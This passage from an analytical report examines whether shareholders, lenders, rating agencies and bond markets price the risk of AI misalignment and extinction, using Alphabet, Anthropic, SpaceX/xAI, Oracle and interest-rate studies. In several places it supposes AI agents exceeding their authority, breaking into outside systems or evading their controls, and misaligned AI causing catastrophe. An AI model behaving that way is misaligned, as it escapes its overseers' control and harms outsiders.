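The wording of the proposals more likely explains that gap. The misinformation proposal was a request for a report from Alphabet, while the oversight proposal would have changed the audit committee's charter. Alphabet replied that it had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. The audit committee had already met 13 times that year, and Glass Lewis suggests investors may have worried about adding to its work. An investor could therefore want closer oversight of AI and still vote against changing the charter.

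More broadly, Glass Lewis concludes that investors give boards a lot of discretion over AI as long as companies can show they are managing the important risks. Alphabet's investors don't defer to the board on everything, though. Excluding Class B votes, an estimated 96 percent wanted equal voting rights and only 41 percent approved of executive pay. If they trust the board on AI, it may be because they think directors know more about it than they do, or because they have not yet seen it go badly wrong.

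Under its standard guidelines since 2025, Glass Lewis generally does not recommend votes against directors over AI oversight unless poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. A costly misalignment failure could meet that condition, but a break-in that mainly harmed outsiders might not. The firm plans to stop issuing standard voting recommendations in 2027 and to help clients apply their own policies instead.

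Another possibility is that investors see little financial risk in AI failures. The popularity of the data-sourcing proposals fits this explanation, because copyright claims had already cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and no misalignment incident has cost a comparable amount. But climate proposals also won more support than the one on board oversight, without any comparable lawsuit. A fairer test would be an ISS-backed proposal asking a developer with no controlling founder to report how often its agents exceed their authority. No such proposal appears to have gone to a vote.

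### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

Anthropic's public shareholders have even less voting power than Alphabet's. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects those directors, and its trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly.

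Suppose shareholders propose that Anthropic publish the failure rate of its agents in every security test. If the founders oppose the proposal, it can receive at most 49.9 percent of the vote, even if every other shareholder supports it. The shares sold in the public offering are about 9 percent of the company, but they carry only about 4 percent of the vote if all ordinary shares have equal votes.

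Page and Brin would lose votes if they sold enough of their Class B shares, but Anthropic's founders, who have each pledged to donate 80 percent of their stock, can give away most of it without weakening their control. The special share loses its power once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power over the board has no end date, although it can be amended.

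The structure also protects the board from shareholders who want less spending on safety. At most companies, an activist investor can threaten to replace the directors. Westcott describes how the hedge fund Starboard Value pressed TripAdvisor to deploy AI faster and then won four of the ten board seats in a settlement. A fund that wanted Anthropic to cancel or extend its training delay of November 2026 couldn't win control of the board this way, because the trust chooses most of the directors. Whether the structure makes Anthropic's models safer depends on the founders and trustees, whom public shareholders can't remove.

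Investors who first bought shares in the November 2026 offering can't submit even an advisory proposal under Rule 14a-8 until November 2027, because the rule requires at least a year of ownership. That is probably too late for any meeting before 2028, and the SEC may have rescinded the rule by then. Newly public companies also rarely face such proposals. Cooley identified 26 companies that had gone public since 2016 and received shareholder proposals in the 2026 season, and none had listed after 2021.

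## Lenders, bondholders and credit ratings

Lenders can set conditions before they lend, although they don't vote at annual meetings. AI developers and the companies that build data centres for them borrow heavily, so lenders could charge an unsafe developer more or refuse to lend to it. On the published evidence, they charge more for heavy debt, weak cash flow and dependence on a few customers, but no known rating or loan term depends on how a model behaves.

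### What a lender can gain and lose

A lender gets back at most its money plus the agreed interest, however well the borrower does. Suppose a developer has assets worth $100 billion and owes $20 billion, so its shares are worth $80 billion. If it releases a powerful model early, there is a 60 percent chance that its assets will grow to $200 billion and a 40 percent chance that a disaster will leave only $10 billion. Ignoring interest, the shares are then worth $108 billion on average, a gain of $28 billion. The lenders get $20 billion if the release goes well and $10 billion if it doesn't, for an average of $16 billion, a loss of $4 billion.

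Lenders therefore have more reason than shareholders to oppose such a gamble. But shareholders absorb smaller losses, so lenders mainly have to worry about a failure large enough to make the borrower default, meaning miss a payment or go bankrupt. Few developers could insure against a loss that large.

### From the chance of default to the interest rate

Suppose a safe government bond pays interest at rate r, and a developer pays r + s, where s is the credit spread. If the yearly chance of default is p and lenders lose a share L of what they are owed, they break even on average when

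(1 + r + s) × (1 − p × L) = 1 + r.

For small risks, this gives the approximation

s ≈ p × L.

If misalignment adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of default, and lenders would lose 60 percent of the loan in a default, the spread should rise by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 percentage points. On a $10 billion loan, that is $12 million a year in extra interest.

The same danger can matter much more to shareholders than to lenders. In the earlier valuation example, a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious model failure reduced a $2 trillion developer's value by 13 percent. If one such failure in ten led to default, the yearly chance of default would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, and lenders would ask for only those 0.12 points of extra interest.

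An effect this small would be hard to detect. Traders measure credit risk partly through credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against a borrower's default. In mid-October 2026, the yearly cost of a five-year swap on Oracle, a cloud company, rose overnight by 0.26 percentage points to 2.88 percent, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. The misalignment charge in the example is less than half of that increase.

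Spreads also include more than the expected loss. In November a swap on CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, cost 13.14 percent a year. Dividing by 0.6 gives a 21.9 percent yearly chance of default, or about 71 percent over five years. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) gives a similar figure, 68 percent. The same calculation gives Oracle a 28 percent chance of default over five years, although historically only a few percent of companies with its credit rating have defaulted. Part of the gap compensates investors for uncertainty and for holding debt that might be hard to sell in a crisis. Even if investors wanted three times the expected loss from misalignment, the charge would be only 0.36 percentage points.

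Credit markets react to safety failures when the costs are large enough. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010, a five-year credit default swap on BP cost less than 0.5 percent a year of the debt it insured. By late June it cost more than 5 percent, and Fitch had cut BP's credit rating by six notches. BP never defaulted. No AI incident so far has threatened a developer with costs on that scale.

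### What rating agencies examine

Moody's, S&P and Fitch grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. Grades from AAA down to BBB− (Baa3 at Moody's) are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no junk debt, so a borrower just below investment grade usually pays noticeably higher interest. To rate a company, S&P first assesses the strength of the business and its debt relative to its cash flow, then adjusts for factors such as liquidity and governance.

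SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the closest example of a frontier developer that all three agencies have rated. Moody's rated it Baa1, Fitch BBB+ and S&P BBB, according to Freedom 96.9's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. Euronews (2026) reports that Moody's cited computing deals with Anthropic and Google, worth a combined $75 billion, as a sign of the AI business's potential. S&P weighed SpaceX's strong launch and satellite businesses against its young AI business and need for capital. Fitch relied on more than $90 billion of liquidity and a promise to keep debt within two to three times yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), according to Asianet Newsable.

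Fitch also treated Elon Musk's control of SpaceX as a constraint on the rating, according to AllMind AI's *SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering*. Of the reported reasons, this is the closest to a concern about the company's conduct, but rating agencies also worry about one person's control at companies with low-risk products.

Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June 2026, but Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller competitor of the big three rating agencies, had already rated it BB+, one notch below investment grade. Xu, in *Anthropic's Credit Rating Revealed*, reports that KBRA saw figures for revenue and adjusted operating income but not for free cash flow, and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. Neither this account nor EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026)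 mentions any assessment of model safety.

Rao's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that bankers for both companies have pressed for investment-grade ratings. Investors' expectations for Anthropic have since fallen. The investment firm Blackstone, which helped finance Anthropic's chips, had expected an investment-grade rating but told investors in October that the rating might be lower, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) discusses the possible lower rating alongside the $900.9 billion of commitments in Anthropic's prospectus.

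Rating agencies lack even basic financial information about AI. S&P says that the six largest US cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, don't quantify their returns on AI investment, so it has to assume that the investment will work out (Nangle, *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, 2026). An agency without this information is unlikely to know how often a model evades its controls. Mark Habib of S&P has acknowledged that some debt-like obligations may also escape the agency's analysis (EconoTimes, *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure*, 2026).

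Rating agencies might eventually treat misalignment much as they treat cyber risk. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a company that keeps consumers' credit records. In May 2019, some 20 months after Equifax disclosed the breach, Moody's lowered its outlook on the company to negative because of the breach's effect on cash flow. By then Equifax had set aside about $690 million for legal claims and faced years of higher security spending.

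### Loan terms and covenants

A covenant is a promise the borrower makes in a loan or bond contract, such as to keep debt below three times earnings. If the borrower breaks it, lenders can usually demand repayment or better terms. A covenant could require a developer to have outsiders test its models, or to stop using a model after a serious incident.

No such covenant appears in the published accounts of the main deals. SpaceX sold $25 billion of notes in June 2026 at fixed interest rates, from 5.35 percent for five years to 6.65 percent for thirty, according to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*. The rates don't depend on anything xAI's models do. One of Anthropic's loan agreements does depend on performance, but the condition is the delivery of computing power. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, from Amazon's filings, that Anthropic can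 borrow from Amazon as Amazon delivers agreed amounts.

The reported reasons for the SpaceX, Oracle and Anthropic ratings don't include safety incidents or a forced halt either. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) also leaves them out of its list of things to watch, which covers whether AI makes money, how long demand will last, overcapacity, and debt-like commitments. This is weaker evidence than a search of the contracts would be, but most loan agreements are private, and SpaceX sold its notes under a rule that lets companies sell to large institutions without registering a prospectus with the SEC.

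Ordinary loan clauses could still apply to a model failure. Loans to riskier borrowers often let the lender act if the borrower leaves a large court judgment unpaid or breaks the law in a way that seriously harms its business. Some let the lender refuse to lend more after a "material adverse change", which might include a government order to withdraw the developer's best model. These clauses protect the lender after a failure, but they don't make borrowing cheaper for a developer with safer models.

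Lenders have written more specific incentives into other contracts. In 2019 the Italian energy company Enel sold a $1.5 billion bond whose interest rate would rise by 0.25 points if renewable sources made up less than 55 percent of its generating capacity by the end of 2021. An AI developer could similarly agree to pay a higher rate if its agents broke into outside systems. The same 0.25-point increase on $10 billion of debt would cost $25 million a year, much less than the $1.7 billion that a three-month release delay might cost Anthropic. It would also give the developer a new reason not to disclose break-ins.

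### What moves AI credit

Swap prices rose steeply in autumn 2026 while AI shares fell. The table draws on KSL, Duprey and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

| Borrower | Business | Mid-October | 25 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing power | Above 10% | 13.14% | – |
| SoftBank | Invests in AI companies | 4.24% | – | – |
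| Oracle | Cloud computing and software | 2.88% | 3.77% | 3.85% |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and xAI | – | 2.96% | – |

Swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached record prices in October, though they cost much less than Oracle's. If traders were charging mainly for misalignment risk, they would have little reason to worry more about CoreWeave, which doesn't train frontier models, than about Alphabet, which does.

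CoreWeave's finances explain its price better. It owes nearly $50 billion, and its net interest cost rose from $267 million to $640 million in a year, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. It lost $626 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2.6 billion. Its chief executive responded to the market's doubts by pointing to signed contracts worth about $104 billion at the end of June, but those contracts will cover its debts only if the customers can pay.

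Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI, which accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to pay it. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and called OpenAI a "key credit risk" (The Decoder, *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*). PPC Land reports that cloud infrastructure, which needs heavy spending long before it earns anything, will grow from 27 percent of Oracle's revenue to almost 60 percent in two years. On 4 December, after reports that OpenAI had missed its quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20 percent, the cost of a credit default swap on Oracle's debt rose by another 0.21 points.

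Delays are also expensive, because the owner keeps accruing interest on a finished data centre that the developer can't use until the grid connection is ready. On a $10 billion project financed at 8.5 percent, each month of delay costs about $71 million, nearly six times what the 0.12-point misalignment charge adds to the same debt in a year.

Bond investors had similar concerns about SpaceX. Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management described xAI's cash burn as bolted onto a strong satellite business, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). SpaceX's notes soon traded at wider spreads than their ratings implied, as Bao reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Lobby S&P for a BBB− Rating*. Investors evidently disagreed with the rating agencies, but the reported reasons were financial.

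### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when the same companies are each other's suppliers, customers, investors and lenders. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and lends to it, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services. If Anthropic ran short of money, Amazon could lose a customer, an investment and a loan at the same time.

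The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion (Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026)). The figure combines debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it is the most they could owe, not a forecast of losses. The Bank also expects their AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies (Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). In December 2025, it had already warned about lending to AI companies, mainly out of concern that a fall in their value would cause losses on loans (BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*).

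In its November report, the Bank writes that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. But its summary treats this as a cyber and operational risk, meaning that a faulty agent might disrupt a bank's systems. The summary discusses AI debt separately and attributes its risks to interest rates, uncertain earnings and the pace of data centre construction.

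The same bank could face both risks. Suppose a bank uses a developer's agents to process payments and has also lent money to the owner of the developer's data centres. A serious fault in the model could halt the payments and, if customers left the developer, endanger the loan.

### Guarantees, parents and chips

Many lenders have little reason to study a developer's conduct because a stronger company backs the debt. In mid-2025 xAI sold secured bonds paying 12.5 percent a year. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 xAI was deep in debt and that regulators were scrutinising it because its chatbot had spread sexualised images. SpaceX then absorbed xAI. Bloomberg (2026) reports that SpaceX used much of a large loan to pay off the expensive debt of Musk's AI and social media companies, and the June notes refinanced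 a $20 billion bridge loan. SpaceX's five-year notes paid 5.35 percent, less than half of xAI's old rate, and getting that lower rate did not require making xAI's models safer.

Anthropic has borrowed indirectly, through a company set up for the purpose. The company raised about $35 billion, bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent pays the lenders. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes this guarantee as residual-value support, which generally means that the guarantor makes up the difference if the chips are worth less than agreed. Xu reports that the senior debt pays 5.75 percent, while about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which depends on Anthropic's own credit, yields about 8.5 percent.

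The guarantee removes almost all of the developer's risk from the senior rate. Suppose Broadcom has a 0.2 percent chance of failing in the same year that Anthropic stops paying. If misalignment raises Anthropic's yearly chance of default by 0.2 percentage points, the chance that both fail rises by only 0.0004 points. If senior lenders would lose 60 percent of their money when both fail, the senior spread should rise by 0.00024 points, a five-hundredth of the increase an unprotected lender would charge. This assumes that the two failures are unrelated, which is optimistic because Broadcom sells chips to AI companies.

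Junior lenders bear Anthropic's risk, and the 2.75-point difference in rates is the clearest price anyone has put on it. But that price covers every reason Anthropic might stop paying, as well as the fact that junior lenders are repaid last. A 0.12-point charge for misalignment would be about 4 percent of the difference. More lenders may soon bear this risk, since banks are planning another $60 billion of chip financing for Anthropic, including $18 billion of junior debt.

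The guarantee also gives Broadcom a reason to care how Anthropic's models behave, because it could lose billions if a disaster stopped the rent payments. No published term lets Broadcom inspect Anthropic's safety work. Unlike an ordinary lender, Broadcom also profits when Anthropic grows and needs more chips, so it may be more willing to accept the risk.

### When a developer's revenue stops

A government might order a developer to withdraw its models after a serious incident. In a similar case, California suspended the driverless permits of General Motors' Cruise robotaxis in October 2023. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and GM gave up on robotaxis the following year after spending more than $10 billion. GM's shareholders bore the cost, and its car business kept paying its lenders.

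Anthropic has no car business to fall back on, but it has a lot of cash. It held $112.4 billion at the end of June 2026, and its share sale in November raised about $94 billion more before fees. Radar Digital reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September. Anthropic could therefore pay those commitments with no revenue, though staff and other costs would use up some of the remaining cash. A halt of a few months would hurt shareholders far more than lenders. OpenAI could have less time, because it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to figures that Cape Fear Advisors cites.

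The effect of a halt on the developer's suppliers depends on how long the developer must keep paying them. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX's bondholders can count on less than $4 billion. TeraWulf, a data centre company, has a 20-year lease with Anthropic in Kentucky. Equipment and property leases often require the tenant to pay even if it can't use what it rented, but that promise is worth little if the tenant is bankrupt.

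Oracle's lenders are more exposed. If an order shut down OpenAI's main products for a year or two, Oracle might lose around half of its contracted revenue while still owing about $156 billion. S&P concluded that if OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would be left with data centres it couldn't fill. It makes no difference to Oracle whether OpenAI fails because of weak sales or a runaway model, so a lender that charges for Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is also charging for the risk of misalignment, though that share of the charge is unknown and probably small. Publishing better safety tests wouldn't lower the charge unless lenders began to read them.

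Chips are good collateral when only one developer fails, because the lender can lease them to a competitor. If governments responded to an accident by restricting every frontier developer, demand for the chips would fall just as the lender needed to sell them. If that raised the loss on default from 60 to 90 percent of the loan, a 0.2 percent yearly chance of default would add 0.18 percentage points to the spread instead of 0.12.

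## What markets can say about catastrophe for everyone

If governments halted every frontier developer, lenders would still have chips to sell and an economy to sell them in. In the most extreme form of misalignment, an AI system that nobody could control could destroy most of the world's wealth or kill everyone. Lenders might then have no chips and no buyers, and shares, bonds and insurance policies would fail together. The effect this danger should have on a single share is easy to calculate, but it may never appear in market prices.

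### What a chance of total loss does to one share

Suppose investors put the chance of extinction within T years at P, and think the danger is the same every year. The yearly rate h is

h = −ln(1 − P) / T.

A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year. In the earlier valuation example, investors divided a developer's $80 billion of cash flow by 4 percent, their required return minus growth, to get a value of $2 trillion. Extinction would end the cash flow, so they should add the annual risk to the 4 percent and divide by 5.05 percent instead, which gives a value of about $1.58 trillion, or 21 percent less. A 25 percent chance over ten years is about 2.9 percent a year, and it cuts the value by 42 percent.

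These figures assume that the danger never ends. If it lasted only ten years, the cuts would be about 8 and 21 percent.

Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity is about AI in general, not Anthropic's models. Nolan gives no time span for the estimate, but if Amodei meant the next thirty years, that risk would cut the share's value by only 8 to 19 percent.

As in Pinter's model, a developer that made its own models safer would share the benefit with its rivals. If one company accounts for a fifth of the 1.05 percent yearly risk of catastrophe and halves its share, the total risk falls by a tenth. That raises the company's $1.58 trillion value by about 2 percent, or $34 billion. A rival with the same prospects gains just as much without spending anything on safety.

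### Why the discount may not appear

The 21 percent cut assumes that investors have somewhere safer to put their money. Suppose an AI developer's shares and a supermarket's shares would each be worth $100 without the danger. An investor who sells the developer to buy the supermarket faces the same chance of extinction, so the danger is no reason to prefer either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, make the same point about shares and bonds, because extinction would reduce the return on both to −100 percent. Both prices could fall to $79 only if people saved less and spent more, which would also raise interest rates.

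Relative prices can reveal a danger that threatens some companies more than others. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which found that shares fell further at companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. An AI that killed everyone would affect all companies alike, so comparing their share prices would not reveal the danger in this way.

Betting on extinction is pointless unless other investors become more worried about it first. Someone who bets against Anthropic's shares can profit if investors become frightened and the price drops, but if extinction comes without warning, nobody is left to pay or collect. The same is true of a catastrophe bond or a credit default swap.

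Holders of AI shares also own a chance of enormous gains. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 10 percent chance that a developer becomes ten times as valuable, and an 80 percent chance that nothing changes. Ignoring the time they have to wait, the shares are worth

0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

times their ordinary value. If the chance of extinction doubled at the expense of the "nothing changes" case, the shares would lose less than 6 percent. They would still look expensive, although investors thought there was a one in five chance that everyone would die.

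Fear of AI can raise the price of AI shares. Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that people buy these shares partly as insurance against AI taking away their income. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI might pay a high price for shares that would rise sharply if that happened. Extinction risk weakens this motive, because the insurance is worthless if nobody survives.

A catastrophe that destroyed most wealth but left people alive would affect prices differently. Survivors would badly need money, so investors who feared such an event would want safe bonds that would still pay out. Their demand would push bond yields down, and AI shares would fall relative to bonds. Low yields are therefore compatible with fear of this kind of catastrophe.

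### The interest-rate argument

If extinction risk can't show up in relative prices, it might still show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It has five premises:

1. Real interest rates rise when people want to save less, because less money is available to borrow.
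2. People who expect to die soon save less, because they won't be there to spend the money.
3. People who expect to be much richer soon also save less, because an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be later.
4. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would cause either extinction or explosive growth.
5. Investors as a group are good at using public information.

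If all five are true, long-term real rates should be high when transformative AI is close. At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably not coming within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong.

A standard formula called the Ramsey rule expresses the first three premises:

r = d + k × g,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, and k measures how much people want to keep their spending steady. The term d measures how much they discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it. With d at 1 percent and k at 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would raise the real rate from 3 to 31 percent. A 1.05 percent yearly chance of extinction would add about 1.05 points.

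Chow and colleagues also built a model that allows for uncertainty. They assumed a 2 percent yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, rising to 4 percent later, and a 15 percent chance that such AI would be misaligned and kill everyone. The model's 30-year real interest rate was 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI never arrives. A 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points.

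The real rate depended very little on safety, rising only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent when the assumed chance of misalignment went from zero to 100 percent. Even if the argument is right, a high real rate would show that investors expected transformative AI soon, but we could infer almost nothing from it about whether they expected to survive it.

The evidence is stronger for growth than for extinction. Chow and colleagues used forecasts from up to 89 countries and found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. For extinction, they had to rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were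 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the second premise, but they don't show how a whole economy would respond to a shared danger.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI might enrich a few people and impoverish the rest. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In such a world, people who depend on wages could reasonably save more. Chow and colleagues had replied to an earlier form of this objection. They argued that rich people count for more in financial markets, so their wish to spend would dominate. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30 percent a year without benefiting almost everyone.

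Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that AI could create much better things to buy. If a dollar will buy a cure for ageing in 2045, people have a good reason to save it until then. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. But nobody would be alive to use those goods after extinction, so the objection doesn't affect the argument about extinction.

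The fifth premise is probably the weakest. A reader of the original post argued that traders have no probability of transformative AI in mind, so prices can't reflect one. The usual reply is that traders who ignored it would miss too much profit. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in real rates would reduce the value of US government bonds by about $2 trillion, with roughly half the loss on bonds maturing in more than ten years. Anyone who foresaw the rise could profit by betting against those bonds.

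But the trader might have to wait a decade for other investors to agree, and few firms would fund a losing bet for that long. Another reader noted that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates, even though many of its staff know the arguments about AI. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the bet also fails if a misaligned AI kills everyone before rates rise.

Another suggested way to bet on extinction is to borrow, which doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay $5 on average. If enough people did this, interest rates would rise. But lenders limit how much people can borrow, and anyone who spends everything and then survives is in serious trouble. A person who sees a 10 percent risk may therefore behave much like someone who has never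 thought about it.

### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how they changed around AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It examines ordinary US government bonds and TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation and whose yields therefore measure real interest rates directly.

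Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce such a strong result about 4 percent of the time when they looked at 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time when they looked at 30.

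They then divided the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved around each one. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters brought forward their date for general AI, and showed no significant change around the 13 where they moved it back. Under Chow and colleagues' argument, yields should have risen around the 17, because faster progress should make both extinction and explosive growth seem closer.

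If the Ramsey rule is right, falling yields mean that investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over 30 releases. Bond investors would therefore have had to put that chance at 2.93 percent or more per year in 2022, or at least about 59 percent over thirty years, which is hard to believe.

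The table compares the main explanations that Andrews and Farboodi discuss.

| Explanation | Why good AI news would lower yields | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes seem less likely | People have more reason to save for the future | Cannot be the only cause, because ordinary bonds and TIPS moved differently |
| Consumption will grow more slowly | People save for a poorer future | Fits the yields, but implies that better AI is bad for the economy |
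| AI shifts wealth to shareholders | People who rely on safe bonds expect to be poorer | Compatible with faster growth overall |
| AI makes rich people richer | They save much of the gain, partly in safe bonds | Compatible with higher consumption for most people |
| AI makes government debt safer | Faster growth brings in more tax | The cost of insuring US debt against default barely changed |

Extinction would make both ordinary bonds and TIPS worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, that ratio moved at maturities of nine years and longer, which means investors must have changed their expectations about something in the futures where people survive.

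Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour the explanation based on government debt. Faster economic growth raises US tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, and would lower ordinary bond yields by about 0.7 points if investors priced it fully. On this view, yields fell because investors were more optimistic about AI, and their views on safety played no part.

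Adding more models weakens the pattern. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) studied 47 models, including 23 open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the combined effect was near zero. He found no meaningful difference based on how advanced a model was or whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their dates. Investors might think open models are more dangerous, or expect them to spread the profits more widely. The release dates might also have coincided with other news.

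Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who look for signs of AI optimism in technology companies' huge spending and infer that investors expect high but very uncertain growth. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that the underlying model covers only the upside of AI, so it can't measure fear of catastrophe.

### Real yields at the end of 2026

Real yields have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote. The US 10-year real yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. In July 2026 the government sold 10-year TIPS at a yield of 2.438 percent, the highest at such an auction since 2008, according to Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial site. By early December the yield had reached 2.95 percent (Lange (2026), *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

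The rise of about 1.35 points is slightly more than a new belief in a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years would cause, but there are more ordinary explanations. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three models that attribute much of the year's increase to higher expected short-term rates, which depend heavily on central bank policy. Inflation expectations contributed little. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) likewise found that most of the increase since February was in real yields.

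AI can also raise interest rates for reasons unrelated to extinction. Developers and cloud companies borrow to build data centres, and people whose AI shares have risen spend more. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) found that weaker housing investment was offsetting the effect of data centres for the time being.

In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought this showed that markets don't confidently expect 30 percent growth soon, but said even 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years would be equally hard to detect, because it would add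 only about one percentage point to a rate that has risen by more than three since the pandemic.

### What a high valuation implies about safety

Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion at its record price on 3 December. Its shareholders can profit only if people survive and the company keeps enough of what its models earn, so the price suggests that investors take that possibility seriously. The price is hard to reconcile with a belief that everyone will probably die soon. A 50 percent chance of extinction within five years would cut the value of the $2 trillion developer by 78 percent, unless investors also expected its cash flow to grow by about 20 percent a year indefinitely.

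Smaller risks are much harder to detect in a share price. The developer is worth $2 trillion to an investor who requires a return of 10 percent, expects growth of 6 percent and sees no danger. An investor who saw a 10 percent chance of extinction every ten years would value it the same if they expected growth of 7.05 percent. An investor who applied Amodei's highest estimate to each decade would need to expect growth of 8.9 percent. A high share price therefore can't show whether investors think AI is safe, think it is dangerous but extremely profitable, or have never considered the question.
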